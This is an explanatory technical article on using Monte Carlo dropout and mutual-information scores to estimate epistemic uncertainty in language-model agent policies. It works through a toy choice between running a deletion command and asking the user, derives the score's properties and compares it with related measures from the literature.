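# Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in language-model policies

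## Language-model policies, uncertainty and dropout

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about an input. It runs the input through the network several times, each time setting a different random selection of the network's internal values to zero, and compares the outputs. The technique began with classifiers and regression models, but it also applies to language models that choose actions. If the preferred action changes a lot from run to run, the usual interpretation is that the model lacks knowledge it would need to choose well. That interpretation rests on several assumptions, and explaining them requires a few concepts from machine learning and information theory.

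### A policy over a fixed set of actions

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each available action in a given state. A language model becomes a policy once the list of actions is fixed. For example, an agent working in a user's terminal might receive the request "clear out the old logs". Its state is the prompt, which contains the request, the directory listing and whatever has happened so far. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent in this example has only two actions, RUN (execute a deletion command) and ASK (ask the user a question first).

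The model only assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, used these probabilities to build a policy for a text-only grid world with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". For each command, they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens given the prompt, then rescaled the products to sum to one. For example, if the only allowed actions are RUN, with probability 0.06, and ASK, with 0.02, and the other 0.92 goes to other text, the rescaled pair is (0.75, 0.25). This list of m numbers, here with m = 2, is the action distribution p. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) describes a variant in which the decoder, at each step, sets the probability of every token that could not continue an allowed action to zero and rescales the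 rest.

Deployed agents often have to choose between acting and asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When the agent stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases); in 13% of cases it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An agent's action probabilities can look the same whether it has several acceptable ways forward or is missing a fact.

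### Entropy

The standard measure of how spread out an action distribution is, and a popular choice of uncertainty measure for agents according to Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the actions and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. For the distribution (0.75, 0.25) the two terms are 0.75 × 0.288 = 0.216 and 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.347, so H is about 0.56 nats. A policy that always picks RUN has entropy 0. An even split has entropy ln 2, about 0.69, the most that two actions allow. With m actions the ceiling is ln m, or about 1.79 for the six grid-world commands.

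### Two ways to arrive at 50/50

Suppose first that the logs are worthless and the user does not mind a question, so RUN and ASK are equally good. The demonstrations in the training data split evenly between them, and the model has learned this split exactly, so p = (0.5, 0.5). More demonstrations would show the same split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not remove.

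Now suppose the directory belongs to an in-house tool that needs its old logs to rebuild a database after a crash. ASK is the right action, but nothing about the tool appeared in training, and the model again outputs (0.5, 0.5). A few examples involving the tool would change that. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast between tossing a coin and guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put the odds at even in both cases, but a dictionary would only answer the question about the word.

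The entropy is 0.69 nats in both versions of the log-clearing task. Any other formula that takes only p as input would also give both versions the same number, because p is the same in both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin whose probability of heads is α. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If nothing is known about the coin and every α between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the probability of heads is the average of α over that range, which is also 1/2, so averaging removes the difference between the two states of knowledge.

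A distribution that puts most of its probability on one outcome doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty is low. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes a classifier that assigns probability 1 to a class at a point far from all its training data, because the fitted curve happens to continue that way. Other curves that fit the data just as well would have taken different values at that point.

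Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when an agent must act at once. It starts to matter when the agent can decline, wait or look for more information, and ASK is one such option.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap when a model sees one feature may separate cleanly when it sees two, so adding a feature can reduce uncertainty that more of the old data could not. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention. If a user asks an agent about "old logs", which could mean older than a week or older than a year, more training examples will not reveal what this user meant. That uncertainty is aleatoric on the definitions above, even though the agent could resolve it by asking one question.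 Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, avoids the two labels and has the agent report its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request as separate numbers, on the ground that the agent should be cautious when the choice is hard but ask a question when the request is underspecified.

### The posterior and the ensemble

What separates the harmless logs from the in-house tool is the range of models that the training data leave open. In the harmless case, every model that fits the data well gives roughly even odds. In the other case, some well-fitting models strongly favour RUN and others strongly favour ASK. Bayesian statistics describes this range with a posterior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters after taking the training data into account. Write w for the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers)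 and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

where p(w), the prior, says how plausible each setting was beforehand and p(D | w) is the probability that the setting assigns to the data. To predict, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability.

A toy example shows the effect of data. Suppose there are only two possible settings, and in the in-house-tool state one gives RUN a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. With no data to favour either, each has weight 1/2, and the average probability of RUN is 0.5. The data then include one demonstration in which a competent operator asks. The two settings gave that outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so their weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and the average for RUN falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A second such demonstration lowers it to about 0.11. In the harmless case, both settings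 would give RUN a probability of 0.5, so any demonstration would be equally probable under either, and the weights and average would stay the same. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually locate epistemic uncertainty in the parameters for this reason.

Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real network, because the weighted average is an integral over every parameter at once and has no closed form. Trying just ten values for each of a hundred parameters would mean 10^100 combinations, and large language models have billions of parameters. Drawing samples from the posterior is possible in principle. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did it about as faithfully as anyone has in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, for a 20-layer image classifier and a small text classifier. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample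 could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) treats the posterior over all weights of a modern language model as intractable, so it works only with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. An adapter replaces a full update to a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. At a rank of 8, the setting in the paper's experiments, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

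The other response is to train several models instead of approximating the posterior. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models, or separately trained adapters on one model, whose predictions are compared. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random parameters, shuffle the data differently for each, and average the predicted probabilities with equal weight. They suggest five networks by default. The members should agree where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere their predictions can differ because of their different starting points. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were distinct from those of their near-exact posterior sampler, though closer to them than the predictions of standard variational inference, a common family of approximations.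 The drawback is that an ensemble of five requires five training runs.

### Dropout during training and after it

Dropout produces something like an ensemble from a single training run, although Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues designed it to stop large networks from overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set (*Dropout*, 2014). For each training example, the procedure sets the outputs of a random subset of the network's units to zero, and the network is run and updated without them. A unit therefore cannot come to depend on any particular other unit. On a standard test of handwritten digits, dropout reduced the error rate to 1.35%, from about 1.60% for the best comparable networks without it.

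The random pattern of zeros is called the dropout mask. A network with n units has 2^n possible masks, and each defines a "thinned" network that shares its weights with all the others. Almost none of these networks is ever trained individually.

Zeroing values makes the total signal weaker, so something has to compensate. Let q be the probability of keeping a value. Srivastava and colleagues left the survivors alone in training and multiplied the weights by q afterwards, when the full network was in use. Current practice mostly does the reverse, which *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes as inverted dropout: divide each surviving value by q during training and change nothing later. With q = 0.9, a value of 1.8 becomes 2.0 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, and its average is still 1.8. (Srivastava and colleagues use the letter p for the probability of keeping a unit, whereas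 the setting named p in the PyTorch software library is the probability of dropping one.)

The correction preserves the average of each individual value, but later layers transform their inputs nonlinearly, so the full network's action distribution only approximates the average over masks.

Dropout is normally turned off after training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns students to switch the network to evaluation mode, since otherwise dropout stays active on test inputs. Monte Carlo dropout deliberately leaves dropout on. Gal and Ghahramani pass the same input through the trained network repeatedly, with a fresh mask each time, and average the results. They also give the procedure a Bayesian interpretation, in which the masks stand in for draws from a posterior. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, presents the procedure more cautiously, as a heuristic in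 which agreement between predictions across many masks suggests that the network is more confident.

K is the number of runs, p_k is the action distribution under mask k, and p̄ is the average of the K distributions. With K = 4, the log-clearing agent might give RUN probabilities of 0.52, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.49 when the logs are harmless, and 0.95, 0.08, 0.90 and 0.07 when they belong to the in-house tool. Both sets average to 0.5. If masks do behave this way, comparing the runs would clearly show a difference that a single distribution hides.

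### The claim as a chain of premises

The usual score for this disagreement is the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the separate p_k. To read a high score as epistemic uncertainty, one has to accept four premises:

1. **Masks behave like posterior samples.** The thinned networks must differ from one another roughly as parameter settings drawn from the posterior would: little where the training data settle the matter, and a lot where they do not. The developer chooses the drop rate, and if the spread mainly reflects that choice, the score measures how hard the masks shook the network.

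2. **The entropy difference isolates their disagreement.** Subtracting the average entropy has to remove the spread that every mask shares, as with the harmless logs, and leave only the part that comes from masks favouring different actions.

3. **The action distributions and the score can be computed accurately.** Somebody has to run the model with dropout on and read off a probability for each action, which rules out models available only through an interface that hides their internals. K also has to be large enough for the result not to depend on which masks happened to come up.

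4. **Disagreement over actions reflects missing knowledge.** Two deletion commands with different spelling and identical effect could split the masks although nothing is missing that matters. Conversely, all the masks could agree on RUN because the same gap in the training data affects every one of them.

A score can predict an agent's mistakes even if one of these premises is false, because hard inputs tend to disrupt a network in many ways at once. Izmailov and colleagues similarly argue that good benchmark results do not show that a Bayesian deep learning method approximates the true posterior average. Evidence that the score is useful therefore has to be weighed separately from evidence that it measures missing knowledge.

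## Measuring disagreement by a difference of entropies

In the log-clearing example, the four masks gave RUN an average probability of 0.5 both for the harmless logs and for those of the in-house tool, so H(p̄) is 0.693 nats in both cases. The score is H(p̄) minus the average entropy of the four masks' distributions. For the harmless logs, each mask's distribution is also nearly even, so the average entropy is almost equal to H(p̄) and the score is only 0.0003 nats. For the tool's logs, each mask gives one action a high probability, which lowers the average entropy to 0.264 nats and makes the score 0.429 nats.

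This difference is the mutual information between the action and the dropout mask, and most of the score's behaviour follows from that.

### The action and the mask as random variables

Suppose someone picks one of the K masks at random, runs the model under it and samples an action. Let M be the number of the mask, A the action and s the state. Then

P(M = k) = 1/K and P(A = a | M = k, s) = p_k(a).

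An observer who does not know the mask gives action a the probability (1/K) Σ_k p_k(a), which is p̄(a). The observer's uncertainty about the action is therefore H(p̄). On learning that the mask is number k, the observer switches to p_k, with entropy H(p_k), and the average of this over all masks is (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k). Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other, so

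I(A; M | s) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the score also measures how much a single sampled action reveals about the mask. Suppose half the masks give RUN a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. Seeing the agent choose RUN then raises the probability that the mask came from the first half from 0.5 to 0.99. If every mask gives RUN a probability of 0.5, the choice reveals nothing about the mask and the score is zero.

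### The score as an average divergence

The same number has a second form, which makes several of its properties easier to prove. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

which is the average extra surprise, in nats, for someone who expects q when the actions really come from p. The order matters, since KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) usually differ.

Start with the entropy of the average. Replace the p̄(a) outside the logarithm with its definition, leave the one inside alone, and move the average over masks to the front:

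H(p̄) = −Σ_a p̄(a) ln p̄(a)
= −Σ_a [(1/K) Σ_k p_k(a)] ln p̄(a)
= (1/K) Σ_k [−Σ_a p_k(a) ln p̄(a)].

Now subtract the average entropy, (1/K) Σ_k [−Σ_a p_k(a) ln p_k(a)]. The two logarithms combine:

I(A; M | s) = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_a p_k(a) [ln p_k(a) − ln p̄(a)]
= (1/K) Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄).

The score is thus the average divergence of each mask's distribution from the mean distribution. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence for two masks, and the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weights for any number of masks. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) gives the same proof with a posterior in place of the equally weighted masks.

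This form also splits the score into one contribution per mask. For the in-house tool, the distributions under the four masks diverge from p̄ by 0.495, 0.414, 0.368 and 0.440 nats, which average to 0.429 as before.

### Why it is a proxy

Ideally, one would measure I(A; W | s, D), the information that the action carries about the network's unknown parameters W, given s and the training data D. Its formula is the same, except that it averages over the posterior instead of over masks. In practice, the dropout mask M replaces W.

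As a statement about masks, the score involves no approximation. The approximation enters when someone reads it as a statement about parameters. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, put an "approximately equal" sign between the entropy difference and the mutual information for this reason: they average over a substitute distribution, because the exact posterior is out of reach. For dropout, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, separate two steps. As the number of passes grows, the score converges to the mutual information under the dropout distribution. The step from there to the mutual information under the posterior is an approximation that more passes don't improve. (A finite number of masks adds sampling error of its own.)

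### Three states with the same average

The following states all have p̄ = (0.5, 0.5), and so the same total uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

If every mask gives 0.5/0.5, each H(p_k) is also 0.693 and the score is 0. The score is 0 whenever all masks give the same distribution, however spread out it is.

If half the masks give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other half give the reverse, each mask's distribution has entropy 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. The average distribution is 0.5/0.5, which has entropy 0.693 nats, so the score is 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats.

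If half the masks give two outcomes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other half give the reverse, each mask's distribution has entropy 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats. The average distribution is 50/50 and has entropy 0.693 nats, so the score is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats.

The second of the four premises holds in one clear sense, in that the subtraction removes spread that all masks share. But the score rises slowly at first as the masks diverge. When half the masks give RUN a probability of 0.7 and ASK 0.3, and the other half reverse these, disagreement accounts for only 12% of the total uncertainty. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it accounts for 92%. Entropy is nearly flat around an even split, so a mask's probabilities have to become quite lopsided before its entropy falls by much. An agent that asked for help whenever the score passed 0.1 nats would not ask in the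 0.7/0.3 state.

### Upper and lower limits

The score is never negative, and it is zero only if all the masks agree. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = p̄(a)/p_k(a),

−KL(p_k ‖ p̄) = Σ_a p_k(a) ln [p̄(a) / p_k(a)] ≤ Σ_a [p̄(a) − p_k(a)] ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the actions to which mask k gives some probability. On those actions p_k adds up to exactly 1 and p̄ to at most 1, which gives the last step. Each divergence is therefore zero or more, and equals zero only if p_k = p̄. An average of such numbers is zero only if every one of them is.

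The score cannot exceed H(p̄), because the average entropy subtracted from H(p̄) is never negative, and H(p̄) cannot exceed ln m for m actions. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that a confident average prediction therefore guarantees a low score. They were studying images that an attacker has altered so that a classifier confidently picks the wrong class. An attack that lowers the entropy of the prediction also lowers this upper bound on the score. For an agent whose average distribution gives RUN a probability of 0.99, the bound is 0.056 nats. The score reaches this bound if one mask in a hundred gives ASK a probability of 1 and the other ninety-nine give RUN a probability of 1.

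The score also cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of masks. Since p̄(a) is the average of K non-negative numbers, one of which is p_k(a), it is at least p_k(a)/K. The ratio p_k(a)/p̄(a) is then at most K, so each divergence is at most ln K. The score reaches this limit when each mask assigns probability 1 to a different action. In the grid world with six commands, the limit with five masks is 1.61 nats, although six actions would allow 1.79. A threshold in nats that suits one action list and one value of K may therefore be wrong for another.

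### Small disagreements and variance

When the masks differ only slightly, the score is close to a weighted sum of variances. Write p_k(a) = p̄(a) + d_k(a), where d_k(a) is the deviation of mask k. If the deviation is small compared with p̄(a), expanding the logarithm gives

p_k(a) ln [p_k(a) / p̄(a)] ≈ d_k(a) + d_k(a)² / (2 p̄(a)).

Summing over actions eliminates the first term, because both distributions add up to 1. Averaging over masks turns the squared deviations into variances:

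I(A; M | s) ≈ ½ Σ_a Var[p_k(a)] / p̄(a).

In the 0.7/0.3 state, the variance is 0.04 for each action, so the formula gives ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.080, close to the exact score of 0.082. The formula is less accurate in the 0.99/0.01 state, where it gives 0.480 instead of 0.637, because the deviations are almost as large as the average.

Smith and Gal had made a similar argument to explain why several researchers could detect altered images from the variance of the predicted probabilities, a measure that had no particular theory behind it. They expand the logarithm around a probability of 1, which yields the sum of variances without division by p̄(a). The two versions agree when there are two actions with equal average probabilities, but they differ when an action is improbable. If half the masks give RUN a probability of 0.01 and half give it 0.03, the score is about thirteen times as high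 as when they give it 0.49 and 0.51, although the variance is the same. The higher score may be desirable if the agent's rare action is a deletion.

### Merging actions

Suppose the agent can run either of two deletion commands with identical effects, or ask. Under half the masks, these three options have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and under the other half they have 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 0.105 nats. If the developer counts the two commands as one action, deletion has probability 0.8 and asking 0.2 under every mask, so the score drops to zero.

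Merging actions can never raise the score. Let G be the group of merged actions and p(G) its total probability. Entropy obeys the identity

H(p) = H(p after merging) + p(G) × H(p within G),

where "within G" means the probabilities inside the group, rescaled to add up to 1. Applying this to both terms of the score gives

score before merging = score after merging + [p̄(G) H(p̄ within G) − (1/K) Σ_k p_k(G) H(p_k within G)].

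The expression in brackets is p̄(G) times another disagreement score, computed for the choice within the group, with each mask weighted by p_k(G). This score is never negative, and it is zero when every mask that gives the group nonzero probability divides that probability among the group's members in the same proportions.

The plain sum of variances can rise when options are merged, even though merging discards information. Suppose half the masks give probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to two deletion commands and a third option, and the other half give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Merging the two commands raises the summed variance from 0.135 to 0.18. The mutual information stays at 0.193 nats, because every mask splits its deletion probability evenly between the commands.

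The same identity shows how a shared preference lowers the score. Suppose every mask gives a third action, WAIT, a probability of 0.9. Half the masks divide the remaining 0.1 between RUN and ASK in the ratio 99 to 1, and the other half in the ratio 1 to 99. The score is then 0.064 nats, a tenth of the earlier 0.637. The masks disagree as much as before about what to do if the agent doesn't wait, but the agent chooses RUN or ASK only a tenth of the time.

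### Other measures on the same states

Several other formulas measure the disagreement among a set of distributions. The table applies them to the three worked states and to a fourth with a lopsided average, in which half the masks give RUN a probability of 0.29 and half give it 0.01, so p̄ = (0.15, 0.85).

| Probability of RUN under each half of the masks | Score (nats) | Entropy of majority votes | Variance of P(RUN) | Average pairwise divergence | Reverse mutual information |
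|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | undefined (ties) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.082 | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.169 | 0.087 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 2.252 | 1.614 |
| 0.29 and 0.01 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

Majority-vote disagreement gives each mask one vote, for its most probable action, and takes the entropy of the vote shares. A vote counts the same whether the mask gives that action a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Vote entropy can also reach its maximum when the masks barely differ. If half the masks give RUN a probability of 0.51 and half give it 0.49, the vote entropy is 0.693 nats, while the mutual information is 0.0002 nats. In the lopsided state, the vote entropy is zero because all masks vote for ASK, although half of them give RUN 29 times the probability that the other half do. One advantage of voting is that it requires only each mask's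 top action, not the probabilities.

The variance of the probabilities has a decomposition of its own. For a single action,

p̄(a)(1 − p̄(a)) = (1/K) Σ_k p_k(a)(1 − p_k(a)) + Var[p_k(a)],

which for the 0.7/0.3 state reads 0.25 = 0.21 + 0.04. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, a method for exploration in reinforcement learning, use a general formula that covers this and the entropy version: take some measure of spread, apply it to the average distribution, and subtract its average over the separate distributions. Entropy as the measure of spread gives mutual information, and variance gives the variance of the models' mean predictions. On the first three states in the table, variance and mutual information agree on the order. They disagree about the lopsided state, which has half the variance of the 0.7/0.3 state but a higher score, because mutual information gives more weight to changes in small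 probabilities.

The average pairwise divergence compares the masks with one another instead of with their mean:

(1/K²) Σ_j Σ_k KL(p_j ‖ p_k).

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) introduced reverse mutual information, which also compares each p_k with the mean but swaps the order, averaging KL(p̄ ‖ p_k). The pairwise average equals mutual information plus reverse mutual information. Expanding it gives −(1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) − (1/K) Σ_k Σ_a p̄(a) ln p_k(a), and adding and subtracting H(p̄) splits this into the two terms. The rows of the table are consistent with this (0.082 + 0.087 = 0.169 in the second).

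For two actions with half the masks at x and half at 1 − x, the score, the variance, reverse mutual information and pairwise divergence all rise as x moves away from 0.5, so they rank such states identically. The rankings differ when a few masks are extreme. Suppose nine masks in ten give RUN a probability of 0.5 and the tenth gives it one in a million. The score is 0.064 nats, below the 0.082 of the 0.7/0.3 state. Reverse mutual information is 0.557, more than six times its value in that state, and pairwise divergence is 0.622, nearly four times. As the tenth mask's probability for RUN goes to zero, both divergence measures grow without limit while the score hardly changes.

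Researchers disagree about whether a measure of missing knowledge should be able to become infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues think it should, and give the example of a machine that lights up either red or green when a button is pressed. Someone knows that the colour is always the same, but not which one it is. The two possible models give green a probability of 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. Mutual information compares each model with this average, which they argue treats the average as the truth when the truth is one of the models. The pairwise measure compares the models with each other, and it is infinite here because a person who adopts the wrong model will see a colour that the model considered impossible. The mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is also a justifiable value because one press of the button would settle the question and provide exactly that much information.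 The pairwise measure suits someone who must commit to a single model and wants to know how badly it could fail, while mutual information suits someone deciding whether an observation is worth making.

The same paper shows that quite different sets of predictions can have the same mutual information. Suppose 13 of 200 masks give RUN a probability of 0.99, 13 give it 0.01 and the remaining 174 give it 0.5. The mutual information is about 0.083 nats, almost the same as in the 0.7/0.3 state, but the pairwise divergence is 0.29 instead of 0.17. A developer who worries about a small minority of masks with sharply different predictions might therefore prefer the pairwise version.

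Experiments don't settle whether mutual information or pairwise divergence is the better measure. Schweighofer and colleagues ran Monte Carlo dropout on image classifiers and used each measure to separate ordinary photographs from ones unlike the training data. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Pairwise divergence had an AUROC of 0.720 and mutual information 0.682. On a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the figures were 0.860 and 0.829.

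*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, found the opposite order on a different task. It used several measures to choose which handwritten digits to label next for a small ensemble. Mutual information led to the best accuracy of the three divergence measures, and pairwise divergence and reverse mutual information came last overall. The paper also compared how the measures rank images, using an ensemble of ten larger networks. The rankings from the three divergence measures were highly correlated on test images similar to the training data. The correlations were weaker on images from a different collection, though still among the strongest of any pair of measures tested. The choice of formula thus matters more on unfamiliar inputs, which a measure of epistemic uncertainty is meant to detect.

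Reverse mutual information is easier to estimate than mutual information when the output is a whole sentence. Nobody can sum over all possible sentences, but reverse mutual information can be estimated using only sentences sampled from the averaged model, whereas an equally exact estimate of mutual information requires samples from every model separately. Malinin and Gales tested reverse mutual information with ten English-to-German translation models. Given French text, the models tended to copy the input to the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower for French than for English input. Two estimates of reverse mutual information still distinguished French from English input, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80. This advantage disappears with a fixed list of actions, because one can compute every measure in the table exactly from the K distributions.

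### From committees to dropout

Researchers first measured this kind of disagreement to decide which data to label. In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled examples, and a person then labels the further examples expected to improve it most. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, which samples several models that fit the labels so far, has each one predict the label of every candidate, and requests the label of the candidate on which their votes are most evenly split. For text classification, McCallum and Nigam (1998) replaced the votes with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's distribution from the committee's mean, which is the second form of the score derived above.

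Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at the formula from a different starting point. They wanted to choose the input x whose label y would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the parameters:

H(W | D) − E_y[H(W | D, x, y)].

Calculating the mutual information between the label and the parameters directly requires a new posterior for every candidate input and possible label, and then the entropy of each posterior over a huge number of parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions from individual parameter settings. This form needs only the current posterior and the entropies of a few label probabilities. A high value means that the average prediction is uncertain while individual parameter settings give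 confident predictions, so the settings must disagree. The method is therefore called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian process classifiers, for which good approximations to the posterior exist. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy labels along the boundary between the classes. Total entropy and query by committee both did badly on this dataset because neither method separates noise from disagreement. On many of the real datasets, total entropy did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

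Gal and colleagues brought BALD to neural networks by replacing the posterior samples with dropout masks. Starting from 20 labelled digits, their network needed 335 further images to reach a 5% error rate when BALD chose them, compared with 835 when they were chosen at random. Choosing by total entropy took 355 images, and choosing by an even simpler score, one minus the highest average probability, took 295. So the subtraction contributed little in that test, as one would expect if most of the digits were unambiguous. Choosing by the average standard deviation of the class probabilities took 695 images. *OFAL* (Khorsand and Pourahmadi, 2025) still computes the two entropy terms from dropout passes, then adjusts images by gradient descent to raise the score and create new training examples.

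Depeweg and colleagues call H(p̄) the total uncertainty, the average entropy the aleatoric part and the difference the epistemic part, though whether the last two names are apt is disputed. Their Bayesian neural networks, which did not use dropout, predicted numbers in settings where the amount or shape of the noise varied with the input. In one setting, the training data formed three clusters with few points in between. The entropy difference was highest where data were scarce, whereas total uncertainty did not pick out those regions. They then used each quantity to choose 150 batches of new data and measured the log-likelihood of held-out data, for which higher is better. The difference gave better results than total uncertainty in the three-cluster setting (−1.79 against −1.92) and in a simulated control problem with complex noise (1.18 against 0.57). In a third setting, where the outcome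 followed one of two curves at random, the results were about equal (−2.04 and −2.06) because total uncertainty was high in the same places as the epistemic part.

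## Whether dropout masks are samples from a posterior

The score can be computed from any set of action distributions, whether they come from dropout, separate models or a random number generator. It can be read as epistemic uncertainty only if the masks vary as parameter settings drawn from the posterior p(w | D) would. Gal and Ghahramani argue that they approximately do, because dropout training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Their paper states the result for deep Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, restates it for neural networks with a prior on their weights, and this version is easier to follow.

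### Dropout training as inference

The argument uses variational inference: pick a family of simple distributions, then search it for the member closest to the posterior.

Dropout defines the family. Dropping a unit has the same effect as zeroing every weight that carries its output to the next layer, so a random mask on the units is also a random mask on the weight matrix:

W = Θ diag(z).

Here Θ is the learned matrix, and z has one entry per unit, equal to 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Θ holds each weight at its value when its unit is kept, so it already includes the division by q. Masking every layer this way gives a probability distribution r(w) over settings of all the network's weights.

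Suppose the last layer of the log-clearing agent computes the log-odds of RUN from two units, with weights 3 and −1, and q is 0.9. Then r assigns probability 0.81 to the pair (3, −1), 0.09 to each of (3, 0) and (0, −1), and 0.01 to (0, 0). Training can change the weights 3 and −1 but not the four probabilities.

The search minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from r to the posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

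KL(r ‖ p(w | D)) = −E_r[ln p(D | w)] + KL(r ‖ p(w)) + ln p(D),

where E_r is the average over masks. The last term is the same for every Θ, so it doesn't affect the search. The first falls as the masked networks give the training data more probability, and the second grows as r moves away from the prior.

Ordinary dropout training minimises nearly the same thing. Let the data be N demonstrations, with action a_n taken in state s_n. The first term is then a sum over demonstrations of −ln p(a_n | s_n, w), averaged over masks. Drawing one fresh mask per demonstration gives an unbiased estimate of that average, and dropout training does exactly this. For the second term, Gal and Ghahramani assume a Gaussian prior with some variance v for each weight. They show that in a layer with many units the term is close to (q/2v)‖Θ‖² plus a constant, where ‖Θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Dividing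 everything by N leaves

(1/N) Σ_n −ln p(a_n | s_n, w_n) + λ‖Θ‖², with λ = q / (2Nv).

This is the standard classification loss plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often use anyway.

For prediction, r takes the posterior's place in the weighted average over parameter settings, and K masks approximate the average over r:

p(a | s, D) ≈ ∫ p(a | s, w) r(w) dw ≈ (1/K) Σ_k p_k(a) = p̄(a).

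The score then estimates the mutual information between the action and weights drawn from r. For r to be a good substitute for the posterior, its family must contain a good approximation, and training must find it. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate criteria. The derivation guarantees neither, and even the closest member of the family can be far from the posterior.

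### What the derivation requires

Dropout masks can be treated as posterior samples only if the model was trained with dropout. Such training adjusts Θ so that its masked versions fit the data. In a model trained without dropout, the masked versions were never fitted to the data, so their disagreement shows how the network's output changes when parts of it are removed.

Dropout masks also have to be applied at the same places in the network, and at the same rate, in training and at test time. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 at test time draws weights from a distribution that training never optimised. In layers without dropout, every run uses the same weights, which amounts to treating those weights as known exactly. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation puts dropout before every weight layer.

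For dropout masks to be samples from a posterior, the loss must also be a negative log-likelihood, because Bayes' rule uses the likelihood p(D | w). Cross-entropy loss on demonstrations meets this condition, as does squared error, which is the negative log-likelihood under Gaussian noise, up to constants.

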